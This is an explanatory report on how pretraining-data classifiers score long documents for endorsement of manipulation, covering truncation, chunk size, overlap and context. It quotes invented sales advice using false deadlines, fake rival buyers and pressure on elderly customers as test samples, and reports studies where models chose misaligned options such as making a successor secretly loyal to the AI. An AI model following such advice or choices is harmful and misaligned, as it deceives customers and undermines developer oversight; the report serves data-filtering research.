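# Scoring long texts for endorsement of manipulation: by chunk or by whole document

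## What is being scored, and how can a passage and its document disagree?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gains most of its knowledge in pretraining. In this first and longest stage, it learns to predict how text continues, using billions of web pages, books and manuals. A shorter stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers choose what goes into pretraining, but nobody can read billions of documents, so they use software to score each one, then keep, drop or alter it according to its score.

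Most of this scoring measures quality. A newer aim is to shape the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act when it has a choice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists what various groups have tried: filtering out documents or single words, rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones, tagging harmful text with a special marker, and adding synthetic documents that model good behaviour. All but the last need a way to pick out the texts to treat.

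A developer might want to identify text that endorses manipulating people. With a short text, this mostly requires reading it correctly. A long text is harder to judge because one passage may recommend manipulation while the surrounding document does not, or later condemns it.

### Does pretraining text shape behaviour?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of this, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the largest commercial models have, and varied only the text about AI systems. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more got ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. In one model's documents, the AI does what its developers would want (the aligned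 choice), and in the other's it makes the misaligned choice.

They then asked each model questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The first column of figures covers the questions used to generate the synthetic documents, while the held-out questions had no matching documents. The last column gives results for the first column's questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

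| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text helped, and adding good examples helped much more. In the third row, the model trained with extra misaligned examples behaved better after post-training than the one without them, which counts against the idea that bad text simply makes bad models. But when the same kind of documents were added only near the end of training, the post-trained figure rose to 42%. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. They had only one run per condition, at roughly $35,000 a model, and a two-way choice is a crude test of behaviour.

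OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used the same documents to train models similar to its o4-mini reasoning model. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, where the models chatted with users or carried out tasks, it made no consistent difference whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. The effect is therefore well supported on tests that resemble the training text, but doubtful on those that don't.

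All of this concerns text about AI. Neither experiment tested whether text that doesn't involve AI, such as a sales handbook that recommends deceiving customers, makes a model more manipulative. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on a narrow set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on assistant replies with incorrect advice about health, law, careers or personal finance also misbehaved on unrelated questions. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports something similar for OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model. Wrong career advice made some of its answers to everyday interpersonal questions worse, though at a lower rate than its answers about safety and harm. These results are a reason to want a score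 for endorsement of manipulation, but they come from wrong advice in assistant replies, not manipulative advice in web documents, and they don't show that acting on the score would change a model's behaviour.

### Endorsement, depiction and discussion

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses that person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Their list of manipulative cues includes appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Because the urgency has to be false, telling a customer that an offer ends on Friday is plain information if it does end on Friday.

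A text endorses manipulation when it recommends or approves of influencing people by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them, or treats doing so as normal. The wording can be perfectly courteous. Take this invented piece of advice for letting agents:

> When a couple cannot decide, it is often kindest to settle the matter for them. Mention that another party is viewing at four, whether or not there is one.

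It contains nothing rude or threatening and never uses the word "manipulate". Endorsement can be even subtler when the writer treats the practice as normal: "As in previous years, we told tenants the discount was about to end, and renewals came in nicely." The writer plainly sees nothing wrong with this, though the sentence doesn't advise anyone to do it.

Depiction shows manipulation without recommending it, as a novel or a court report might: "Mr Hale told the widow that another buyer was waiting. There was no other buyer, and she signed that afternoon." Discussion analyses it: "Imaginary rivals work because people hate to lose a home they have begun to picture as theirs. Ask the agent to put the competing offer in writing." All these examples involve the same trick and use many of the same words, so a classifier that reacts to the topic will confuse them. Warnings may even use alarming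 words more often than recommendations do.

Developers already draw a similar line for other harms. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into "Topical" ones, which discuss a harm, and "Toxic" ones, which promote it. Toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web collections they examined and topical pages 3.4% to 10.6%, so a filter that cannot tell them apart could easily remove more discussion than endorsement. Most of their classifier's false alarms were depictions, pages that reported hateful statements without approving of them. Their five categories cover hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm, but not manipulation, for which the proportions may be quite different.

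### Chunks, scores and thresholds

A chunk is a contiguous piece of a document that a classifier scores separately. Language models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a chunk of 512 tokens, a common size, holds roughly 380 words. The chunk score measures how strongly the chunk endorses manipulation, here from 0 (not at all) to 1 (plainly). The classifier flags chunks that score above a set threshold, such as 0.5.

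The document score is the single number for the whole text. A model may produce it directly, or a formula such as the maximum or the mean may combine the chunk scores.

Developers have to score billions of documents, so they use classifiers that take little compute. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A large language model labels a sample of documents, a small classifier learns to imitate those labels, and the developer runs the small classifier on every document and applies a threshold. Many such classifiers also truncate documents, discarding any text beyond a fixed length.

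Idahl and colleagues trained small language models that label 18 properties of a document at once. One of these models processed about 500 million documents in about three and a half hours on 3,936 graphics processors. Their instructions for judging safety distinguish discussing a harmful topic for educational purposes from promoting it, and another property measures how far commercial interests influence a text. None of the 18 properties is manipulation, so a developer who wanted to score it would have to define it, collect the labels and train the classifier.

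A small part of a document can determine the label for the whole. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* searched the full text and flagged the entire document if, for instance, a word such as "robot" and a word such as "kills" appeared anywhere in it. It flagged a podcast transcript that contained the host's promotion of a free networking course, followed by a remark that humans and an equally intelligent species would fight until one side was gone. Tice and colleagues accepted losing such documents so that the filter would miss as little as possible, and they considered the method unsuitable for production models.

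### Two invented texts

Two examples illustrate the problem. Text A is a handbook for people who sell service plans for household appliances, and Text B is the memoir of a former sales coach. Each text is ten chunks of 512 tokens, or about 3,800 words.

| Chunk | Text A, the handbook | Text B, the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welcomes new staff | Recommends inventing a shared home town to win trust |
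| 2 | Describes the service plans | Recommends asking about illness in the family and selling to the worry |
| 3 | Explains how to prepare for a call | Recommends quoting a "usual price" that nobody has ever paid |
| 4 | Advises listening and taking notes | Recommends staying until the customer is too tired to argue |
| 5 | Explains the prices | Recommends claiming that the neighbours have signed |
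| 6 | Answers common objections | Recommends making customers feel guilty about the salesman's time |
| 7 | Recommends pressing confused customers with false deadlines | Recommends inventing a rival buyer |
| 8 | Goes through the paperwork | Recommends calling on elderly customers when they are alone |
| 9 | Sets out cancellation and refund rights | Describes a complaint from a customer's daughter and calls the methods wrong |
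| 10 | Covers follow-up after the sale | Withdraws the advice and asks readers not to use it |

Chunk 7 of Text A is no ruder than the rest of the handbook:

> Some customers get confused when they have several plans to compare. You can spare them the worry by telling them that today's price ends at six, even in weeks when it does not, and by having the form ready to sign.

In the early chapters of Text B, the coach addresses the reader directly and expresses no regret. Chunk 2 reads: "Ask after the family first. A man who has just told you about his wife's operation does not want to hear about broken boilers as well, and you can let that work for you." The coach doesn't disavow this advice until chunk 10: "I taught all of this for nineteen years. It was wrong, and I would ask you not to do any of it."

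A perfect classifier would score chunk 7 of Text A near 1 and the other nine chunks near 0. In Text B, it would score the first eight chunks high and the last two low. The developer would still not know what to do with either document, because that depends on what the document score is meant to measure.

**Should one bad section mark the whole text?** The argument for marking Text A is that a reader who follows the handbook will deceive confused customers, despite its nine decent chapters. Those chapters may even make things worse by presenting the trick as ordinary good practice. Removing the document may also do little harm to the model's capabilities. The keyword filter of Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of it harmless, and the filtered model averaged 48% over seven capability tests, against 49% for the unfiltered one. A mildly worded passage can still be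 unsafe to keep. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, includes 35 sentences that annotators marked as invitations to substance abuse in its count of the harms of keeping text. One of them is a shop's advertisement for cannabis gummies.

On the other hand, nine tenths of the handbook is useful, so a mark on the whole document is wrong for most of its text. Chunk 9, for example, tells people how to cancel a plan, which a deceived customer needs to know. The same audit records similar losses of useful text, including practical health information whose removal, in one annotator's view, would hurt people with the condition. A developer could cut only chunk 7 and keep the rest.

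**Should a late rejection clear the text?** As a whole, Text B argues against manipulation, and with more authority than a writer who had never practised it would have. There is some evidence that models behave better when their training data includes bad conduct presented critically than when it leaves bad conduct out. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models of 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after unrelated extra training in mathematics. A model trained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time. The rate rose to 43.8% with only the safest texts, and fell to 33.6% when the researchers added unsafe texts rewritten with explanation and context. In *Alignment Pretraining*, too, the documents that helped often showed an AI considering the misaligned option before rejecting it.

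The case against clearing Text B is that its first eight chunks teach manipulation, and two chunks of remorse do not make the instructions any less usable. A reader who stops at chunk 8 never learns that the coach turned against manipulation. A model in training may miss this too, since Tice and colleagues' models saw only 2,048 tokens at a time, the length of four chunks, for most of their training. The texts that helped in *Safety Pretraining* were also unlike this memoir. Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to put warnings and context before any sensitive idea and to make every sentence safe to read on its own, whereas the warning in Text B comes only after the advice is complete.

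## How much of a long text does a cheap classifier read?

The remorse at the end of Text B can lower the score only if the classifier reads that far, and many don't. Developers mostly run word-count models or encoders over whole corpora. Word-count models use every word of a document but lose nearly all of the word order. Encoders, which keep the order, stop after a fixed number of tokens. For many of them the limit is 512, a tenth of either invented text.

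### Counting words

The usual word-count model is fastText, a free tool from Facebook's researchers. It stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word it met in training. To score a document of N words it averages their vectors and applies one formula:

score = σ( w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N )

Here v₁ to v_N are the word vectors, w is a set of weights learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation takes so little computing that it runs on ordinary processors, and it works on documents of any length.

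The formula gives each word a fixed weight, wherever it appears in the text. Suppose the words in chunk 7 of Text A average +3 inside σ and the words in the other nine chunks average −3. Chunk 7 alone would score 0.95. The whole handbook would average −2.4 and score 0.08, barely above the 0.05 it would get without the false deadlines.

Word order matters a good deal for endorsement. "We told customers the truth and never invented a deadline" contains the same ten words as "We invented a deadline and never told customers the truth", so the formula gives both the same score. fastText can also count pairs of neighbouring words, which would distinguish these two sentences because only the first contains "never invented". But the withdrawal in chunk 10 of Text B is too far from the advice in chunk 2 for any pair of neighbouring words to connect them.

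This crude method judges quality fairly well. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a training collection built from PDF files, reports that a fastText classifier performed nearly as well as an encoder trained to find similar material. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on Arabic web text. fastText kept 170.6 billion words and an encoder kept 136.9 billion, but the encoder's selection produced the more accurate language model. Vocabulary is a decent guide to whether a page is educational, but it is probably a worse guide to whether the page endorses manipulation.

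### Encoders and the cost of attention

An encoder takes in a stretch of text all at once and computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. A small added layer turns the result into a score. Most encoders in use descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned a separate code for each of 512 positions, so it can't take in more than 512 tokens at once. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) equates 512 tokens with about one page.

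Longer inputs take much more computation because of attention, the step in which the model computes how much each token should draw on every other token. An input of n tokens requires n² comparisons. That is about 262,000 for 512 tokens and about 67 million for 8,192 tokens, so sixteen times the text requires 256 times the comparisons. Splitting the longer text into sixteen chunks of 512 tokens reduces the total to about 4.2 million, but then no token in one chunk can draw on a token in another. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes the quadratic growth as the core difficulty in extending what models can read.

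Longformer, an encoder from 2020, gets round it by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours, so the cost grows in step with the length. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced, mixes the two methods. In every third layer each token attends to the entire input, and in the other layers only to tokens within a 128-token window. It accepts 8,192 tokens. Warner and colleagues timed several encoders of similar size on one gaming graphics card, in thousands of tokens per second:

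| Encoder | Inputs of 512 tokens | Inputs of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 180 | not possible |
| GTE-en-MLM | 124 | 47 |
| ModernBERT | 148 | 124 |

GTE-en-MLM, another encoder with an 8,192-token window, loses more than 60% of its speed on long inputs, while ModernBERT loses about 16%. Longformer is slow even on short inputs. In a separate comparison, *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) timed Longformer at 55,500 tokens a second on 512-token inputs, compared with 76,200 for ModernBERT and 98,100 for BERT.

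Speed matters this much because the corpora are so large. FineWeb, a web collection from the company Hugging Face, holds 15 trillion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), scoring it with a small encoder takes 6,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The largest model that Idahl and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters and processes about 50,000 tokens a second on an H100. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take at least 83,000 hours. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly seventeen times as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion-parameter model, so developers have such large models label a sample and use a smaller model for the rest.

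### What FineWeb-Edu's classifier did with long pages

The small encoder in that calculation was used to select FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that it rated most educational. Llama 3 70B, a large language model, first graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The team then used 410,000 of those grades to fit a linear formula that predicts a page's grade from the output of an existing encoder, which they left unchanged. Pages that scored 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu. Many later projects copied this method.

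The team checked the classifier by comparing its decisions with Llama's on the other 50,000 pages, and got an F1 of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pages that deserve the flag, and recall, the share of deserving pages that the classifier flags.

The encoder has a 512-token window, and web pages are often longer. On the classifier's web page, a user, divonysus, asked how the team had handled longer documents (*Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*). Hugging Face replied that its code truncates them to the model's context length. Other projects that use the same recipe also truncate. The documentation for NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, gives 512 tokens as the default maximum for this classifier and two related ones. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of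 French and English models, describes a quality classifier that processed 20,000 documents a second, each truncated to 512 tokens.

Truncation shortens only what the classifier reads. A document that passes goes into the training data whole, so the model also learns from the part the classifier didn't read.

Here is what classifiers with different windows would read of the two invented texts, each 5,120 tokens long:

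| Window | Text A, the handbook | Text B, the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | The welcome to new staff | The advice to invent a shared home town |
| 1,024 tokens | The welcome and the service plans | Two chunks of manipulative advice |
| 4,096 tokens | Eight chunks, including the false deadlines | All eight chunks of advice and none of the rejection |
| 8,192 tokens | Everything | Everything |

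A classifier that reads only 512 tokens would pass the handbook and flag the memoir, even if it judged those tokens perfectly. A developer who thinks that one bad section condemns a text and that a late rejection redeems it would want the opposite results. A larger window doesn't necessarily make the memoir's score fairer, because 4,096 tokens cover all of the manipulative tricks in the memoir but none of the regret.

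### How much text goes unread

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports document lengths in public training collections, which can be used to calculate the minimum share of text that a truncating classifier misses. In FineWeb, half the documents have 388 tokens or fewer. A classifier with a 512-token limit reads at most 512 tokens of each of the others, so it reads at most 450 tokens per document on average. The mean document length is 665 tokens (from a sample of 12,027 documents totaling 8 million tokens), so at least 32% of the text goes unread.

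A classifier with an 8,192-token window would miss at most about 6% of the text in the same sample. The sample contained only 62 complete stretches of 8,192 tokens, and the text beyond the window cannot add up to more than those stretches.

| Collection | Median length in tokens | Mean length in tokens | Unread with a 512-token window | Unread with an 8,192-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web) | 244 | 455 | at least 17% | at most 3% |
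| FineWeb (web) | 388 | 665 | at least 32% | at most 7% |
| DCLM (web) | 614 | 1,170 | at least 56% | at most 15% |
| FinePDFs (PDFs) | 1,230 | 4,725 | at least 89% | at most 63% |
| Dolma books | 77,297 | about 148,000 | at least 99% | at least 94% |

These figures are rough. The book sample contained only 54 books, and Freeburg acknowledges that there is no record of how documents were sampled for the original measurements. New measurements agreed with the old ones for the three web collections but were less certain for PDFs and books.

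*Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) analysed 7.3 million PDFs with readable text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Just 3% of them held half the text. Those documents average about 74,000 words, so an 8,192-token window covers at most a ninth of their contents. When the next-longest documents are included, that window misses at least half of the text in the whole collection, and a 512-token window misses at least 88%.

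Web collections vary too. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, has 41 billion tokens in 24.6 million documents, a mean of nearly 1,700 tokens per document. A 512-token classifier would miss at least 69% of those tokens, even though more than 90% of the documents are under 4,000 tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, a quarter of all tokens are in documents of 131,072 tokens or more.

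A developer who counts documents can easily overlook this, because a 512-token classifier reads more than half of FineWeb's documents in full, and a check on randomly chosen pages would mostly test it on short ones. The unread text is in the long documents, and a sales handbook or a memoir is more likely than most texts to be long.

### When the labelling model reads further than the classifier

Truncation also causes problems during training. Llama 3 can read 8,192 tokens, sixteen times as many as FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and one user complained in a post titled *Limitation* that the classifier's short window wastes Llama 3's longer one. Truncation can also make the training labels unreliable.

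Suppose a large model reads all of Text A and labels it 1 because of chunk 7. The classifier then receives only chunk 1 with that label, but chunk 1 is a friendly welcome to new staff and contains nothing that explains the label. If training penalises squared errors, as in ordinary linear regression, the classifier minimises its error by predicting the average label of all texts with similar openings. If 3 in 100 handbooks that open this way recommend deception later on, all 100 should score about 0.03, and none is flagged. If 60 in 100 guides to seduction do so, all 100 score about 0.6, including the 40 harmless ones.

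The labeller can also see less of a text than the classifier. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German training data, cut documents at 4,096 tokens before a large model graded them. With that limit, a labeller would read the eight chunks of advice in Text B, miss the withdrawal at the end, and label the memoir 1. If a classifier with an 8,192-token window then trained on the complete memoir with this label, it would learn that a withdrawal at the end makes no difference.

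Cutting the text first, so that the large model labels exactly the piece the classifier will read, makes the labels match the input. But a high F1 still doesn't measure accuracy on the rest of the document. If both models stop at 512 tokens, they can agree perfectly about Text A even though neither has read chunk 7.

### Does reading more improve the score?

The most direct evidence comes from Mendu and colleagues. They wrote a long prompt, the Topical and Toxic Prompt, that has the language model GPT-4o classify pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms. A safe page is one unrelated to the harm.

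The test set, TTP-Eval, contains 491 web pages. GPT-4o went through a million random pages from Common Crawl and picked out about 50,000 that were even remotely connected with the five harms. TTP-Eval combines a selection of these, covering every category, with some unrelated pages. Two specialists labelled each page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

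Mendu and colleagues then trained small encoders to reproduce the prompt's labels. GPT-4o labelled 3 million pages, and they trained on a balanced subset of about 250,000. Longformer's F1 for toxic pages was 0.83 with 512 tokens of input and 0.85 with 1,024, and precision and recall each rose by two points. They named the 1,024-token version HarmFormer.

Doubling the window helped a little, by about as much as the spread among the encoders fine-tuned at 512 tokens, which scored from 0.81 to 0.83. The test labels for this comparison came from GPT-4o, not from the specialists, so the scores measure how well the encoders copied GPT-4o. The average gain would also be small if many pages fit into 512 tokens anyway, so we can infer little from it about documents as long as Text A, where even a 1,024-token window ends four chunks before the one with the false deadlines.

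HarmFormer's F1 also varied widely by subject. It was 0.91 for toxic sexual content but 0.51 for hate and violence, where it often misclassified news reports. Polite advice to deceive customers has no telltale words, so a manipulation classifier might well score closer to 0.51, though the study didn't test this.

A second comparison appears to show a much larger difference. Mendu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, on the 491 specialist-labelled pages. To handle long pages, they split each one into 500-character chunks (about 80 words) and used the highest chunk score as the document score. They also gave their prompt to other language models.

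| Judge | What it scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 500-character chunks, highest score taken | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2 Flash with the prompt | the page | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B with the prompt | the page | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o with the prompt | the page | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The first and last rows don't show that scoring whole documents works better than scoring chunks, because the model changed along with the unit. Perspective's training focused on hate, sexual content and bias, so it was likely to miss pages about fraud or self-harm however they were split. Gemini 2 Flash scored whole pages and did no better overall than Perspective did on chunks, although the prompt had been tuned for GPT-4o, putting the other language models at a disadvantage.

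In another of their tests, GPT-4o also beat Perspective, by 0.80 to 0.66, on a public set of 1,680 texts too short to need chunking. Much of its lead on long pages therefore probably has nothing to do with length. To measure how much of the lead does come from length, someone would have to give GPT-4o the same 500-character chunks, and that comparison is missing.

### What the newest small models can read

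Classifiers no longer have to be limited to 512 tokens. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish encoder, describes ModernBERT's design as the standard starting point for encoders in individual languages. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) offers its models in 512-token and 8,192-token versions and reports its clearest gains on long documents. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), software that sorts requests to language models, uses a ModernBERT extended to 32,768 tokens and splits longer texts into overlapping chunks.

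The longer window adds little computing time. At the speeds that Warner and colleagues measured, ModernBERT would need about 28,000 hours on their gaming card to read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in pieces of 512 tokens, and about 34,000 hours in pieces of 8,192. Reading whole documents takes longer mainly because the classifier has to read the text that a truncating classifier skips, whether the pieces are long or short.

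An encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens may still need training on long texts to use them well. Warner and colleagues tested whether ModernBERT could find the long document that answers a query. After training on short texts only, the base model scored 27.4 out of 100, behind GTE-en-MLM at 34.3. After further training on long documents, the two models scored 44.0 and 44.4. The test measured search, but a manipulation classifier would probably also need training on long texts. To detect one bad chunk in ten, it should be trained on long texts that contain one bad chunk in ten, with labels based on the full text.

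Idahl and colleagues avoided encoders partly because of length. They used small text-generating models instead, which can read up to 64,000 tokens, about twelve times the length of Text A. On one H100, the largest labels 27 documents a second, or a million in about ten hours. That is fast enough for a selected part of a corpus, and their own run labeled half a billion documents using thousands of processors. But half of the books in Freeburg's census are longer than 77,000 tokens, so even these models would have to truncate them or read them in pieces.

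## Where should a long text be cut?

In the two invented texts, the cuts fall between topics, but cuts in real texts rarely do. Adding a 30-token copyright notice to the front of the handbook would move every 512-token boundary 30 tokens earlier in the text.

A shift like that can matter, because the bad advice in chunk 7 of Text A depends on two neighbouring sentences. The first is "Some customers get confused when they have several plans to compare." The second tells staff to spare "them" the worry by saying that today's price ends at six, "even in weeks when it does not". Read together, the sentences recommend deceiving confused customers. If a cut falls between them, the first is a harmless observation and the second recommends lying to somebody unspecified.

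### Ways of cutting

The simplest method uses fixed token windows, cutting the text every 512 tokens, for example, regardless of content. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this as fast but liable to cut sentences or ideas in half. If the cut falls between the two sentences, the advice is separated from its target but still contains the lie, so a good classifier would probably still flag it. A cut a few words later is worse, because a classifier could easily flag neither chunk. One chunk ends with telling customers "that today's price ends at six", which is plain information if it's true, and the next begins "even in weeks when it does not", which means little without the first half.

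Overlapping windows repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next. With an overlap of 64 tokens, any passage of up to 64 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. The two sentences total about 55 tokens, so at least one chunk would always contain both. But each window advances only 448 tokens, so Text A needs 12 chunks instead of 10.

A sentence splitter splits text at sentence endings and puts several sentences, often five, in each chunk. It never cuts within a sentence, so "ends at six" stays with "even in weeks when it does not". It can still put the confused customers at the end of one chunk and the advice at the start of the next, and it always separates them when each chunk is one sentence.

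Paragraph splitting cuts at line breaks, so it keeps the two sentences together as long as they share a paragraph. If a handbook gave the same advice as a list, with "Customers who get confused" on one line and the false deadline on the next, paragraph splitting would separate them and lose the connection.

A program can also cut a text at its headings, so that each section becomes one chunk. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes versions that detect titles, tables and figures from the page layout. Chunk 7 stays whole if both sentences are under one heading, such as "Closing the sale". If the handbook described types of customer in one section and sales techniques in another, the target and the advice would be in different chunks. Some sections are too long for the classifier. Recursive chunking, one of the methods defined in *A Systematic Investigation of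 Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), splits them by finer and finer rules until the pieces fit.

Other methods try to cut where the topic changes. One computes an embedding of each sentence, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cuts where neighbouring sentences are least alike. This could separate the two sentences that matter in chunk 7, since the first is about comparing plans and the second is about a price deadline. LumberChunker instead uses a large language model to find where the content shifts within groups of paragraphs. It cuts only between paragraphs, so the two sentences stay together.

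Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, also tested a method in which a language model rewrites the text as separate factual statements, called propositions. A proposition might restore the missing target: "Staff can tell confused customers that today's price ends at six when it does not." But the classifier would then score a paraphrase, and this one no longer makes clear whether the handbook recommends the lie or only reports it.

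### Does overlap help?

Most experiments on cutting concern retrieval, the search for documents or passages that answer a query, and their results on overlap conflict. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested questions about Wikipedia and found no measurable benefit from repeating 10% to 20% of each chunk in the next. A 20% overlap increases the number of chunks by a quarter. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, for Indian government regulations cut into 256-token chunks, an overlap of 32 tokens raised the share of the needed evidence found in the top five results from about 0.87 to 0.90, and worked better than an overlap of 64.

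In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered recall on English articles by 3.0 and 3.9 points, though the first drop could be chance. Recall probably fell because the search could return only a fixed amount of text, and duplicates took up some of it. A classifier that scores every chunk for manipulation has no such limit, so overlap wouldn't lower its recall in this way. Overlap would still add computation, and every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm.

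Some evidence comes from classification, which is closer to the task. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) trained a model that encodes segments separately and then combines them. Overlapping each segment with the previous one by a quarter creates a third more segments, and it brought at most a small gain in F1. On hospital discharge summaries, F1 rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it rose by 0.8 points with 64-token segments but fell by 0.3 with 512-token segments.

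Dai and colleagues also compared splitting by paragraph with splitting evenly. Paragraphs did worse, with 62.9 against 68.5 for even splits on the medical records and 80.1 against 81.2 on the court cases. This was partly because they padded short paragraphs to a fixed length, so less text fitted into the same input. Doubling the input closed the gap on the court cases but not on the medical records.

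### How large should a chunk be?

A small chunk can isolate a short endorsement, while a large one dilutes it. Suppose that only the two quoted sentences of chunk 7 signal endorsement, and that ordinary sales advice surrounds them. The word-count formula, with the same averages as before (+3 for the bad words and −3 for the rest), gives these scores:

| Chunk size in tokens | Share of the chunk taken up by the two sentences | Chunk score |
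|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86% | 0.90 |
| 128 | 43% | 0.40 |
| 256 | 21% | 0.15 |
| 512 | 11% | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the 64-token chunk would be flagged. An encoder should do better because it can give the telling words more weight, but dilution can still affect it.

A 64-token chunk holds only about 48 words, which often leaves out who is speaking and why. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) raises the same objection to judging one sentence at a time, because harmful content interacts with the text around it.

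Retrieval studies have found no single best chunk size. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) found 64 to 128 tokens better for short factual answers and 512 to 1,024 better where the answer needs broader context. In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026), size made almost no difference on average between 64 and 2,048 tokens, but different types of query showed opposite trends. Fact-heavy queries did best at 128 tokens, and scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with whole documents of about 1,300 tokens than with 256-token pieces on questions that require combining several facts.

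Dai and colleagues' classification results split in the same way. Without overlap, F1 on the medical records was 68.0 with 128-token segments and 66.7 with 512-token segments. On the court cases, it rose from 79.7 with 64-token segments to 81.7 with 512-token segments. A single phrase can determine a diagnosis, whereas a human-rights violation depends on who did what to whom. Endorsement of manipulation is probably more like the court cases, which is a reason to avoid very small chunks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

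### When a quotation loses its speaker

Imagine a report of Mr Hale's trial for fraud. One chunk ends: "The prosecution then read from the notes that Mr Hale gave to new salesmen." The next chunk begins:

> Never let a widow sleep on it. Tell her that another buyer is coming in the morning, and stay until she has signed. She will be glad that somebody settled the matter.

This text should score near 0 in the full report, where it is depiction, but near 1 in the second chunk, where it is direct advice to the reader with a justification attached. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the second chunk leaves out the words that show who is speaking.

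An overlap of 64 tokens would bring the attribution into the second chunk. But if the notes run for three chunks, the middle one contains only Mr Hale's advice, and the overlap just adds more of it. Chunking can also hide endorsement. If the author quotes the notes and writes a chunk later, "These notes made me rich, and they can do the same for you", the chunk with the attribution may look like harmless reporting.

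Classifiers make this mistake even when the text includes the attribution, and cutting it off can only make the mistake harder to avoid. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that quote or repeat hateful or false statements in order to reject them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. GPT-4 also labelled 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Across both kinds of reply, GPT-4 made this error 16% of the time when it had failed a separate test of whether the words were used or only mentioned, and 5% when it had passed. Today's large models are much stronger than GPT-4, but a cheap classifier may still be closer to Perspective.

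### Carrying context into a chunk

A developer can add some of the missing context to each chunk before scoring it. The document's title and the current heading are the easiest to add. The title "The Trial of Edward Hale" at the top of every chunk would be a strong hint that the advice is evidence, even in the middle of the notes. But a misleading title, such as "Caring for Our Customers", would make the false deadlines in Text A look kinder than they are.

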